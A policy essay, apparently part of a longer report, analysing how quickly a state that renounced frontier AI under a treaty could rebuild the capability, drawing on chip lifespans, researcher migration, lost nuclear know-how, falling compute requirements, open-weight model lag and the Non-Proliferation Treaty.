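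The United Arab Emirates fits the scheme worst. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and a group of American partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. It could hold about 700,000 chips of the H100's generation. That much compute would be a sign of hard hedging if it had no obvious users, but this site's users are foreign customers. A state research institute has also released open-weight models since 2023, so the country has local expertise. Whether the site gives the Emirates latency depends on whether they could run it without the Americans, who also control the export licences for the chips. Public information doesn't show whether they could.

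Similar AI programmes can come from quite different motives, so chip counts and budgets may not show outside observers whether a state wants insurance or exports. Observers would learn more from how its government reacts when a supplier restricts access. If the government expands domestic training each time Washington tightens its chip rules, insurance is the more likely motive.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

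Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies build it, that it changes quickly, and that governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks most writers use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. They adapt concepts from it, such as deterrence and stability, and learn from what failed. They also use it to open discussion of ambitious ideas, since governments once seriously considered international control of atomic energy.

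That defence supports the idea of latency, but it doesn't justify applying the calculation behind the Iran deal to AI. That calculation would carry over only if nuclear and AI capabilities behaved alike, and they differ in four respects.

Chips have uses besides frontier AI, and Epoch AI's *Frontier Labs Don't Use Most AI Compute* concludes that these uses probably take up most of the world's AI compute. Reactor fuel has a peaceful use too, but inspectors can test a uranium sample to tell whether it has been enriched past the agreed level. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks identical to one that ran a bank's chatbot, so inspectors would have to rely on records of how it was used.

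Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think this rules out traditional arms control. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors could not check compliance without learning economic and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could visit a power plant and learn little about a country's army. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another, since better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating but also lets them infer more about matters outside the inspection.

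Their argument is strongest against agreements that require inspectors to look inside models, since counting chips and recording how much work they do exposes less. In a study of nuclear verification that Hatz reviewed, Mauricio Baker argues that checking AI agreements could be about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods early. A renunciation treaty is also easier to verify than a ban on military AI, because it forbids training above a certain scale no matter who does it, so inspectors would not need to distinguish military models from civilian ones.

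The second difference is that model weights can be copied, whereas a thief who steals a bomb gets only that bomb and the owner loses it. Hatz notes that even supporters of chip controls concede that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. A government that stole or was given a copy of a forbidden model would have broken out without any chips for training, so the breakout time in the table above would not apply to it.

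Capability in AI is also a matter of degree. The IAEA can say how much plutonium is enough for a first bomb, and a state that tests a bomb shows the world it has one. No amount of compute separates safe models from dangerous ones as clearly. A state might exceed a treaty's limit on training compute by 10%, then by 30%, and gain some capability each time without giving its neighbours an obvious moment to react. Breakout time under such a treaty is still meaningful, but it measures how long a state would need to exceed a limit that negotiators chose, and somebody has to keep checking that the limit is in the right place.

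The last difference is that AI helps make better AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that these feedback loops could turn an early lead into a rapid shift in the balance of power. Uranium enrichment also goes faster near the end, but only because little work remains, and the enriched uranium does not speed up the centrifuges.

Suppose instead that a breakout consists of twelve pieces of research, that the first takes a month, and that each finished piece lets the team complete the next in 10% less time. All twelve would take 7.2 months, and the last six would take only 2.5. A state that already had the first six pieces would therefore be much closer than halfway to the forbidden model. The speed-up applies to designing and coding, though, and does little to shorten construction or training runs, so a state short of chips would gain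 less from it.

A state that gives up frontier AI could get help resuming development from AI it did not build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping access to current AI applications. Any bargain that compensates a state with access to foreign models would have much the same effect. Those models can write training software and find faults in it. The supplier could cut off access at the first sign of a breakout, but the state would keep any code and data the models had already produced.

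## How fast talent, chips, data and know-how decay

A state's breakout time changes after it signs a treaty. Five years later, some of its chips will have failed, some of its engineers will have taken jobs abroad, and those who stayed may have forgotten how to rescue a failing training run. These losses happen at very different speeds, and how much they matter depends largely on whether the treaty's limit is fixed or moves with the frontier.

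### Chips

Most of the public argument about how long AI chips last concerns company accounts. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that big technology companies would understate the depreciation of their chips by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts at Alpine Macro thought such fears overstated. The accounting matters less for a breakout than for a stock price. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that an H100 becomes nearly worthless once its power and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. A company would then scrap the chip, but a government in a hurry would run it at a loss until it physically broke.

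The shortest estimate of a chip's lifespan is one to three years, which Shilov of Tom's Hardware attributes to an unnamed Google architect, who added that running chips less hard prolongs their life. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, and faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times, equivalent to 9 faults per 100 chips a year. But engineers can often clear such a fault by restarting the machine, so the share of chips that fail permanently is probably lower.

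Other evidence suggests that chips last much longer. Goedecke, a software engineer, cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load. He also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, the generation before the H100. An anonymous commenter he found said their university cluster had lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, or at most 3.6% a year. The first two claims come from companies with an interest in investors believing them, and the third is an anecdote.

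The H100 may be more fragile than its predecessor, the A100. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that the H100's memory produces errors about three times as often. But memory may not determine how long a chip lasts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American academic supercomputer, and found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip's hardware. It also projected that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures.

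Annual losses of 3.6% to 9% seem reasonable for chips in steady use. At those rates, a state that bought no replacements would still have 62% to 83% of its cluster after five years. If the Google architect is right, the state would have few working chips left unless it had kept most of them switched off.

### Researchers

Countries that attract AI researchers seem to lose them slowly. The best measurement comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year.

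A state that gave up frontier AI would probably lose people faster, because it could not offer the work that keeps researchers in America. India may be a better guide to such a state's prospects. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* reports that India has more workers who list AI skills on their profiles than any other country, but also sends the most AI researchers abroad.

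Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, the most popular destination, had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. More still arrive there than leave, according to Fortune (2026). A small state that signed a treaty now might therefore keep its researchers more easily than in 2017, unless they moved to other countries instead.

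Emigrants can also come back. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, including most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States. The sample overstates how often emigrants return because it includes only people who worked with DeepSeek. Still, a researcher who returns from a leading foreign developer may be more useful in a breakout than one who stayed home and trained small models. The government would have to persuade such people to return at short notice, probably while their employers and host governments tried to stop them.

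Companies lose people much faster than countries do. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to staff a new laboratory, and that October it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division. A rival may also hire a whole team when a project stops. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised $1.3 billion the year before to train its own models. If a renouncing state's AI company closed and a foreign firm hired its staff, the state could lose its most experienced team within weeks. If a domestic bank hired them instead, they would stay in the country but no longer train large models.

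### Data

Stored text lasts indefinitely if it is copied to new disks every few years, which is cheap. A model trained on a 2027 archive would know nothing of later events or later versions of programming tools, which would matter to customers but hardly to a government that wanted a model for codebreaking. Old archives may even gain value, because AI systems write a growing share of new web text. The practice tasks that developers use after pretraining become outdated faster. Problems that were hard for the best models of 2027 will be of little use for training the best models of 2032, so a state that wants to catch up with the leaders needs new ones.

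A state can lose data suddenly for legal reasons. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy its copies. Licences for news archives expire, and hospitals may be allowed to share patient records for one purpose but not another. These losses have no sensible annual rate because they depend on particular contracts and court cases. Legal limits also restrain companies more than governments. A government that has decided to break a treaty can probably change its copyright law, but it cannot train on files that its companies deleted years earlier.

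### Published methods and tacit knowledge

Published methods last as long as somebody can read them, and they can take newcomers surprisingly far. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, which Nautilus describes from heavily redacted records, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design after about three years of part-time work, though the laboratory did not ask them to build it.

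MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building nuclear weapons requires skills that are lost when the people who have them die. They studied the history of bomb programmes and interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. In their most striking case, the Soviet Union received a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article of the same year, they estimated that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers.

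These comparisons do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

Fogbank is a better test, because the same country that had the know-how lost it. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead on American submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it after finishing the last W76 in 1989, and in 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, decided to resume production. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, the agency had kept few records, almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. If "almost all" means nine in ten,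 the number of staff who knew the process fell by about 19% a year over those 11 years.

NNSA staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from the surviving records, but the new material was purer than the original. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a Los Alamos journal, the warhead needed the missing impurity, so staff had to change the process to put it back. The first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late. The problem added $69 million to the cost, including $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice.

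The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the affair showed bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO's findings partly support this. The new factory opened about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the agency neglected the pilot plant when money ran short. But the agency had always allowed two years for relearning the process, and relearning took roughly two and a half years after the factory opened. Bad management made the warhead late, but the work needed years in the first place because Y-12 had lost know-how for a material it had already produced for a generation of warheads.

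Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated a rate of forgetting for a factory that never closed. He used the labour hours that Lockheed spent on each of its L-1011 TriStar airliners. Hours per aircraft normally fall as a workforce gains experience, but Lockheed's rose again when production slowed in the 1970s. Benkard modelled this with a stock of experience that grows with every aircraft and leaks away every month:

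E(t) = δ · E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

E is the stock of experience, q is the number of aircraft built in a month, and δ is the share of the old stock that survives the month. He estimated δ at about 0.96, which means Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience a year.

By an old rule of thumb in the aircraft industry, each doubling of experience cuts the hours per aircraft by 20%. On that rule, a firm that stopped production for a year and lost 39% of its experience would need about 17% more hours for its next aircraft. One that stopped for five years would need a little over twice as many hours as before. These estimates may overstate forgetting in general. The cost of Ford's M-20 armoured car kept falling in 1944 although output had dropped sharply, perhaps because the slowdown was short and the workers were still there.

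Training large models is less repetitive than riveting airliners, but it also depends on practice. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that when Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 chips, hardware failures forced more than 105 restarts in 60 days, or about one every 14 hours. Software handled most of these, but engineers had to step in for at least 35. Meta later published the team's logbook, which put some of the engineers' tacit knowledge in writing for anyone to study.

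How much know-how a renouncing state loses therefore depends on what its engineers do after the signing. If they keep training permitted models, they will forget little. If the state closes its programme, the Fogbank case suggests that after a decade it would need perhaps two years to relearn the work, although AI engineers can practise on small clusters and Y-12's staff had no equivalent. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling the whole system of materials, skills and institutions. A treaty that lets universities and companies train models up to the limit keeps most of that system running.

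### Whether AI can replace the missing staff

An AI system that writes and debugs training software could slow these losses, because a state can keep using a stored model after its staff retire or emigrate. Stanford HAI reports that AI tools raise output by 26% in software development, with smaller gains in work that requires deeper reasoning. A team whose output rose by 26% could lose a fifth of its members and still do as much as before. That would make up for ten years of departures at the 2.3% a year that Sheehan and Zhuang's figures imply, or about thirteen months at Fogbank's 19%. The real gain is probably larger, because the studies behind the 26% mostly tested older tools than the agents available in late 2026, which can do much longer pieces of work alone.

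The calculation assumes that engineers are interchangeable. In fact, a few people know why the last big run failed, and losing them hurts a team much more than losing the same number of other engineers. An AI agent is most useful where somebody has written the answer down, and nobody at Y-12 had recorded that the impurity mattered. But agents could also make good records easier to keep, since an agent that works on every training run can log each fault and decision as it goes.

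Relying on agents may also weaken the skills the state wants to keep. Stanford HAI mentions recent evidence that heavy reliance on AI slows skill development. A national laboratory could then keep all its engineers but have fewer who could manage a training run if a foreign supplier cut off access to its model. Running an open-weight model on the laboratory's own machines would remove the risk of a cutoff, but the model's training data would not cover methods invented after its release.

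A government could test this without breaking a treaty. It could give a permitted training run to engineers who had not done one for several years, let them use current AI agents, and compare their progress with that of a practised team. Until someone runs such a test, estimates of how many experienced people a state needs to keep are guesses.

### The same losses under a fixed and a moving limit

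Suppose the state from the earlier example has 257,000 H100s, enough to train a model with 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and buys no more chips for five years. If the limit stays at 10^27 FLOP, the forbidden run will take longer only because some of the chips have failed. If the limit moves, the run will also take longer because it grows as the leaders get better chips.

*GPU Useful Life*, a set of anonymous notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, reports that chip performance grows three- to fourfold every two years, while the price rises 50–100%. At that rate, new chips would be 16 to 32 times as fast after five years. The notes are a weak source, but their figures are at least consistent with each other. The growth figures imply that performance per dollar doubles every two years, and the notes also report that the rent for an H100 halved from about $2 an hour in 2024 to about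 $1 in 2026. The table assumes that the forbidden run grows only as fast as the chips do.

| Length of the forbidden run after five years | No chips fail | 3.6% fail a year | 9% fail a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 90 days | 108 days | 144 days |
| Moving limit, chips 16 times as fast | 3.8 years | 4.6 years | 6.2 years |
| Moving limit, chips 32 times as fast | 7.9 years | 9.5 years | 12.6 years |

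Broken chips add at most two months to a breakout past the fixed limit. Under the moving limit, the old cluster becomes nearly useless even if every chip still works. The leaders would probably buy more chips as well as better ones, so the estimated breakout times under the moving limit are more likely too short than too long. A state could avoid most of this loss by buying new chips, so a treaty with a moving limit would need closer monitoring of purchases than of the age of existing equipment.

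Skills follow the same pattern, though less steeply. Under a fixed limit, engineers can keep training models just below it, and they learn nearly everything they need for a run of 10^27 FLOP from one of 9 × 10^26. Under a moving limit, a state that buys no chips will soon be unable to train even the models the treaty allows. Its engineers then practise on runs that fall ever further below the limit, while the leading developers keep their newest methods secret. After a few years, the citizens who know most about building a frontier model may be the ones who emigrated.

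## How the falling cost of AI shortens the way back

If a treaty forbids a fixed level of capability, a state that keeps its cluster can get closer to building a forbidden model every year without buying new chips, because developers elsewhere keep finding ways to reach that level with less compute. How much closer depends on how fast the compute requirement falls and how much of the other developers' work the state can use.

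### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Part of the saving comes from better network designs. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes small experiments in which a modern Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, so the saving grew with the size of the run. Better data helps too. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text that other models wrote for training. Epoch suspects that better data explains much of the progress researchers had credited to algorithms.

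Chips also get cheaper. Better chips and better methods together cut the price of training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). But a state that buys no chips after signing doesn't get the saving from hardware. Its breakout gets shorter only through methods, data and other people's models.

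One way to use other people's models is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a stronger one. The developer adjusts the small model's weights until its output is similar to the stronger model's answers, or to its probabilities for each next fragment of text. This takes less compute because the small model learns from clean examples of the tasks that matter. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch describes, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

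That figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, which somebody else had already paid for. Distillation also does little to help a developer surpass the model it copies. It would therefore be much more useful to a state crossing a limit that a foreign model had already passed than to one crossing a limit that no model had reached. If a treaty froze every country's AI at the current frontier, there would be no model above the limit to distil from.

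### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers struggle to measure this because AI systems soon score close to 100% on any test, so few tests cover both old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = s · ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, s is how much capability a developer gains from adding compute, and b is the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb / s) times less compute. They estimated s from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within one generation share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, so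 the compute requirement fell about sixfold a year.

The plausible range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from s. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold fall each year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold one. Extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 generation, so under the formula, methods account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues estimated a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40, when they included only the models with the best methods at each date.

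The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence. Instead of using the formula, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and measures how quickly that amount falls. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement was nearly 60-fold. The paper's overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 200.

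MIRI includes distilled models because it asks how cheaply others can repeat a capability once somebody has shown it. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because they wanted to know the effect of better methods on a developer's own training. MIRI's question is the right one for a state that renounced frontier AI while others continued.

Its estimate is probably too high, though. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, argued in the online discussion of the post that the result came from two models that used compute wastefully, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. MIRI removed them and still got a median of 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still objected that developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and that newer models make up for using less training compute by reasoning for longer when people use them, which takes compute that the estimate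 ignores. Even so, the two sides' predictions were close. MIRI predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 20-fold in a year, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

Estimates of how much methods have improved can depend heavily on the starting model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests, it is slightly ahead of xAI's Grok 4 and slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5, both released about half a year earlier. Epoch roughly estimates that Grok 4 used about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5 about 11 times as much. Methods would therefore seem to have improved far more if progress were measured from Grok 4 than from GPT-5.

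Epoch AI found published estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls between 1.1-fold and 300-fold each year. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 50, though it says this guess might change from day to day. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, and outsiders lack good data on the compute used after pretraining. Some estimates also wrongly assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date. Epoch is also suspicious of the fast estimates because a 10-fold annual improvement would mean that DeepSeek-V3 used compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

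Prices provide a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price users paid to run a model that reached a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of methods, the paper looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers compete too hard to charge much above their costs, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year. These are prices for running models, not training them, so they cannot settle the argument, but they make 60-fold look less likely.

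Over the same period, the price of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. A state therefore pays less each year to use last year's capability, but more to keep up with the leaders.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

A state can skip the training if someone has released the weights of a good enough model. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was compared with. Epoch had earlier found a lag of about three months for 2023 to October 2025.

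The true lag is probably longer than four to six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models do worse on tests with secret questions, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag roughly eight to twelve months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

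The lag also grows and shrinks in cycles, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. A leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach, such as training models to reason before they answer, and the others work out how and close the gap. In a recent example from Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important tests. Amodei may still have been right, since a model can match its rivals on general tests but be worse at breaking into networks.

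On these figures, if a treaty set its limit at the level of today's best model, anyone could download a model at that limit about a year later. The drafters could avoid this only if the countries whose companies release weights agreed to block the release of models above the limit.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain how capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their advantage. When a dollar buys more compute, or the same compute yields better performance, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the *access effect*), and everyone can train a better model with the same money (the *performance effect*).

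Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model reaches a certain performance. A company with a huge budget gets there first. After further improvements a mid-sized company can get there, and eventually an individual can. By then the first company has models far beyond that point. For a state that has given up frontier AI, the access effect makes a fixed limit easier to reach, but the performance effect keeps raising a moving limit.

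Big developers have widened their lead by increasing their spending much faster than others and keeping their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that in 2019 OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4. The lead can narrow when a task has a ceiling on performance, as with reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. It can also narrow when weights leak or their owners release them. A lead doesn't always protect people, because a laboratory with an excellent model of proteins may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse model.

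Events since 2023 largely support this account. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch's index in March 2023, after training on an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 with about a sixth of the compute. By April 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had reached 152, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159. More efficient methods let many more developers match the capability that only OpenAI had in 2023, and the leading developers used their own efficiency gains to build still more capable models.

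The lead is surprisingly short given how much more the leaders spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Pilz and colleagues assumed in the simplest version of their model that everyone must train the AI models they use, but warned that model releases would break this assumption. Because of such releases, a state with no cluster can now get a model better than any that existed when their paper came out.

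### A kept cluster, year by year

Suppose a state signs a treaty when a model at the forbidden level takes 10^26 FLOP to train, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The state keeps 10,000 H100s. Each sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, slightly less than the rate used in earlier examples, because a public cluster probably runs less smoothly than a frontier developer's. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so training the model would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days.

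If a tenth of the chips fail each year, which is near the top of the range of failure rates, and methods cut the required compute by a factor of g each year, the run after n years takes

T = 289 / (0.9 · g)^n days.

With threefold improvement each year, the run takes 107 days after one year and 40 after two, although the state has bought nothing and lost almost a fifth of its chips. The table shows run times for other rates of improvement.

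| Yearly fall in required compute | Who suggests it | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 321 days | 357 days |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, for running models | 107 days | 40 days |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 54 days | 10 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 32 days | 4 days |
| 20-fold | MIRI, overall guess | 16 days | 21 hours |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest average | 5 days | 2 hours |

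A government should expect to need more than two hours to build a forbidden model. The fastest rates come from models that learned from stronger ones, and they leave out the work of collecting data, refining the model and fixing problems. The lower rows show that chips may stop being the main obstacle within a year or two. After that, breakout time would depend mostly on people and data.

Failed runs and experiments lengthen all of these times. Assuming threefold yearly improvement, a practised team that used three times the compute of the final run would need 868 days at the start, 322 after one year and 119 after two. This puts it a little over a year behind a team that made no mistakes.

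The run would also fit in a smaller building each year. To finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a state would need about 32,000 of these chips in the year it signs. With threefold improvement each year, it would need 10,700 a year later and 3,600 the year after that. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that inspectors would start to miss even unconcealed sites at around 10,000 H100s, and within two years the run would fit in a facility well below that size.

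A moving limit lengthens the way back, because better methods help the leaders as much as the state. The largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010, according to a count that Pilz and colleagues cite. If the forbidden run grew at that rate, the state's cluster would need three and a half years to complete it after one year of growth, and nearly sixteen years after two.

### If governments restrict research

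If a cluster loses a tenth of its chips each year, methods need to improve by only 11% a year to make up for the loss. A treaty meant to make the cluster fall behind a fixed level of capability would therefore have to slow research almost to a stop.

Restricting research only in the renouncing state would hardly change the figures in the table, since its engineers could still read foreign papers and download foreign models. It would mainly weaken their skills. A worldwide restriction could change the figures much more. If progress stopped on the day of signing, the run would take 321 days after one year and 357 days after two. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the run would take 214 days after one year and 159 days after two.

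Even a complete stop might not help at first, because a state that was behind when it signed could still learn what others already knew. If its methods were a year out of date, catching up would cut the training run from 289 days to 107 after one year. Chip failures would then start to lengthen the run, to 119 days after two years.

Governments might slow research without banning papers if the important advances need large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI also quotes a developer who worked on GPT-4.5 saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. The experiments with the Transformer suggest that most of the measured gain over the LSTM came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better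 balance between network size and the amount of data, and that the benefits of both grew with the size of the run. If that is typical, a worldwide cap on the size of training runs would also slow the improvement of methods.

This evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as much compute. Better data may also keep lowering the compute requirement when training runs stop growing. Epoch's newsletter notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little. A cap would also have to be low to restrict the state, since its own cluster could complete a 10^23 FLOP experiment in about seven hours.

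## Whether a civilian AI industry makes latency unavoidable

A state could stop its breakout time from shrinking by giving up its cluster. Many people would reply that every modern economy needs a cluster and will therefore be latent. They would argue that civilian and frontier AI both need chips, engineers and data. If having these inputs is enough, any state with a civilian AI industry can already build a forbidden model.

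The same reasoning would wrongly put every country with a nuclear power station close to a bomb. Power stations and bombs both need uranium and nuclear engineers, but countries can buy reactor fuel, and running a reactor doesn't teach anyone to build a centrifuge. According to Goodman's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026), 31 countries use nuclear power. South Korea, for one, has no enrichment plant.

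The AI argument has a similar gap, because "civilian AI industry" can mean very different things. A bank that uses a foreign company's model over the internet needs a subscription and a few programmers. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs some chips and people to maintain them. Only a company that trains large models from scratch needs everything a frontier developer needs, though in smaller amounts. Data matters least to the argument, because a country with no AI industry can collect public text.

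Running models can still take a lot of chips. Suppose ten million people in the country of forty million use AI every day, and the model reads and writes 50,000 fragments of text per person. That is high for a chatbot but low for an agent that writes software. If the model uses 100 billion weights per fragment, at two operations per weight, the country needs 10^23 operations a day. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, so this estimate uses 10^14 useful operations a second per H100. At that rate, about 12,000 H100s could serve the whole country.

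The table shows how long those chips would take to train a forbidden model at the usual 5 × 10^14 operations a second, if the run worked first time. The last column assumes that people use ten times as much AI.

| Size of the forbidden run | 12,000 chips | 120,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 days | 5 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 19 days | 2 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 months | 19 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5 years | 6 months |

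Current proposals cover this whole range. Of the four training bans that *How to Catch a GPU* lists, one starts at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. So the claim is roughly right about chips if the limit is low and wrong if it is high, at least until people use much more AI. The government would also need engineers who can manage a large training run, and it would have to cut off ten million users during the run, which neighbouring states would notice.

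### Article IV and the right to enrich

Negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty meant deciding how much of a nuclear industry a state could keep after renouncing the bomb. Article IV protects every member's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided the member keeps its promises about weapons. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing.

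Goodman, who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, thinks the treaty generally permits both if they do not serve a weapons programme. American negotiators told other governments in the 1960s that this was allowed if inspectors could check the plants and the material, and the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. But the negotiators did not adopt amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel technology and obligations to supply fuel, so no member has to help another enrich uranium.

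Governments have argued about this ever since. Iran says the treaty entitles it to enrich uranium, a claim that Pandey (2026) calls a source of irritation since the 2000s. Goodman replies that Article IV doesn't protect a programme that operates in secret or makes weapons. Under the American position in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, members must also keep states that want weapons from abusing the right, and export controls and sanctions are among the proper means.

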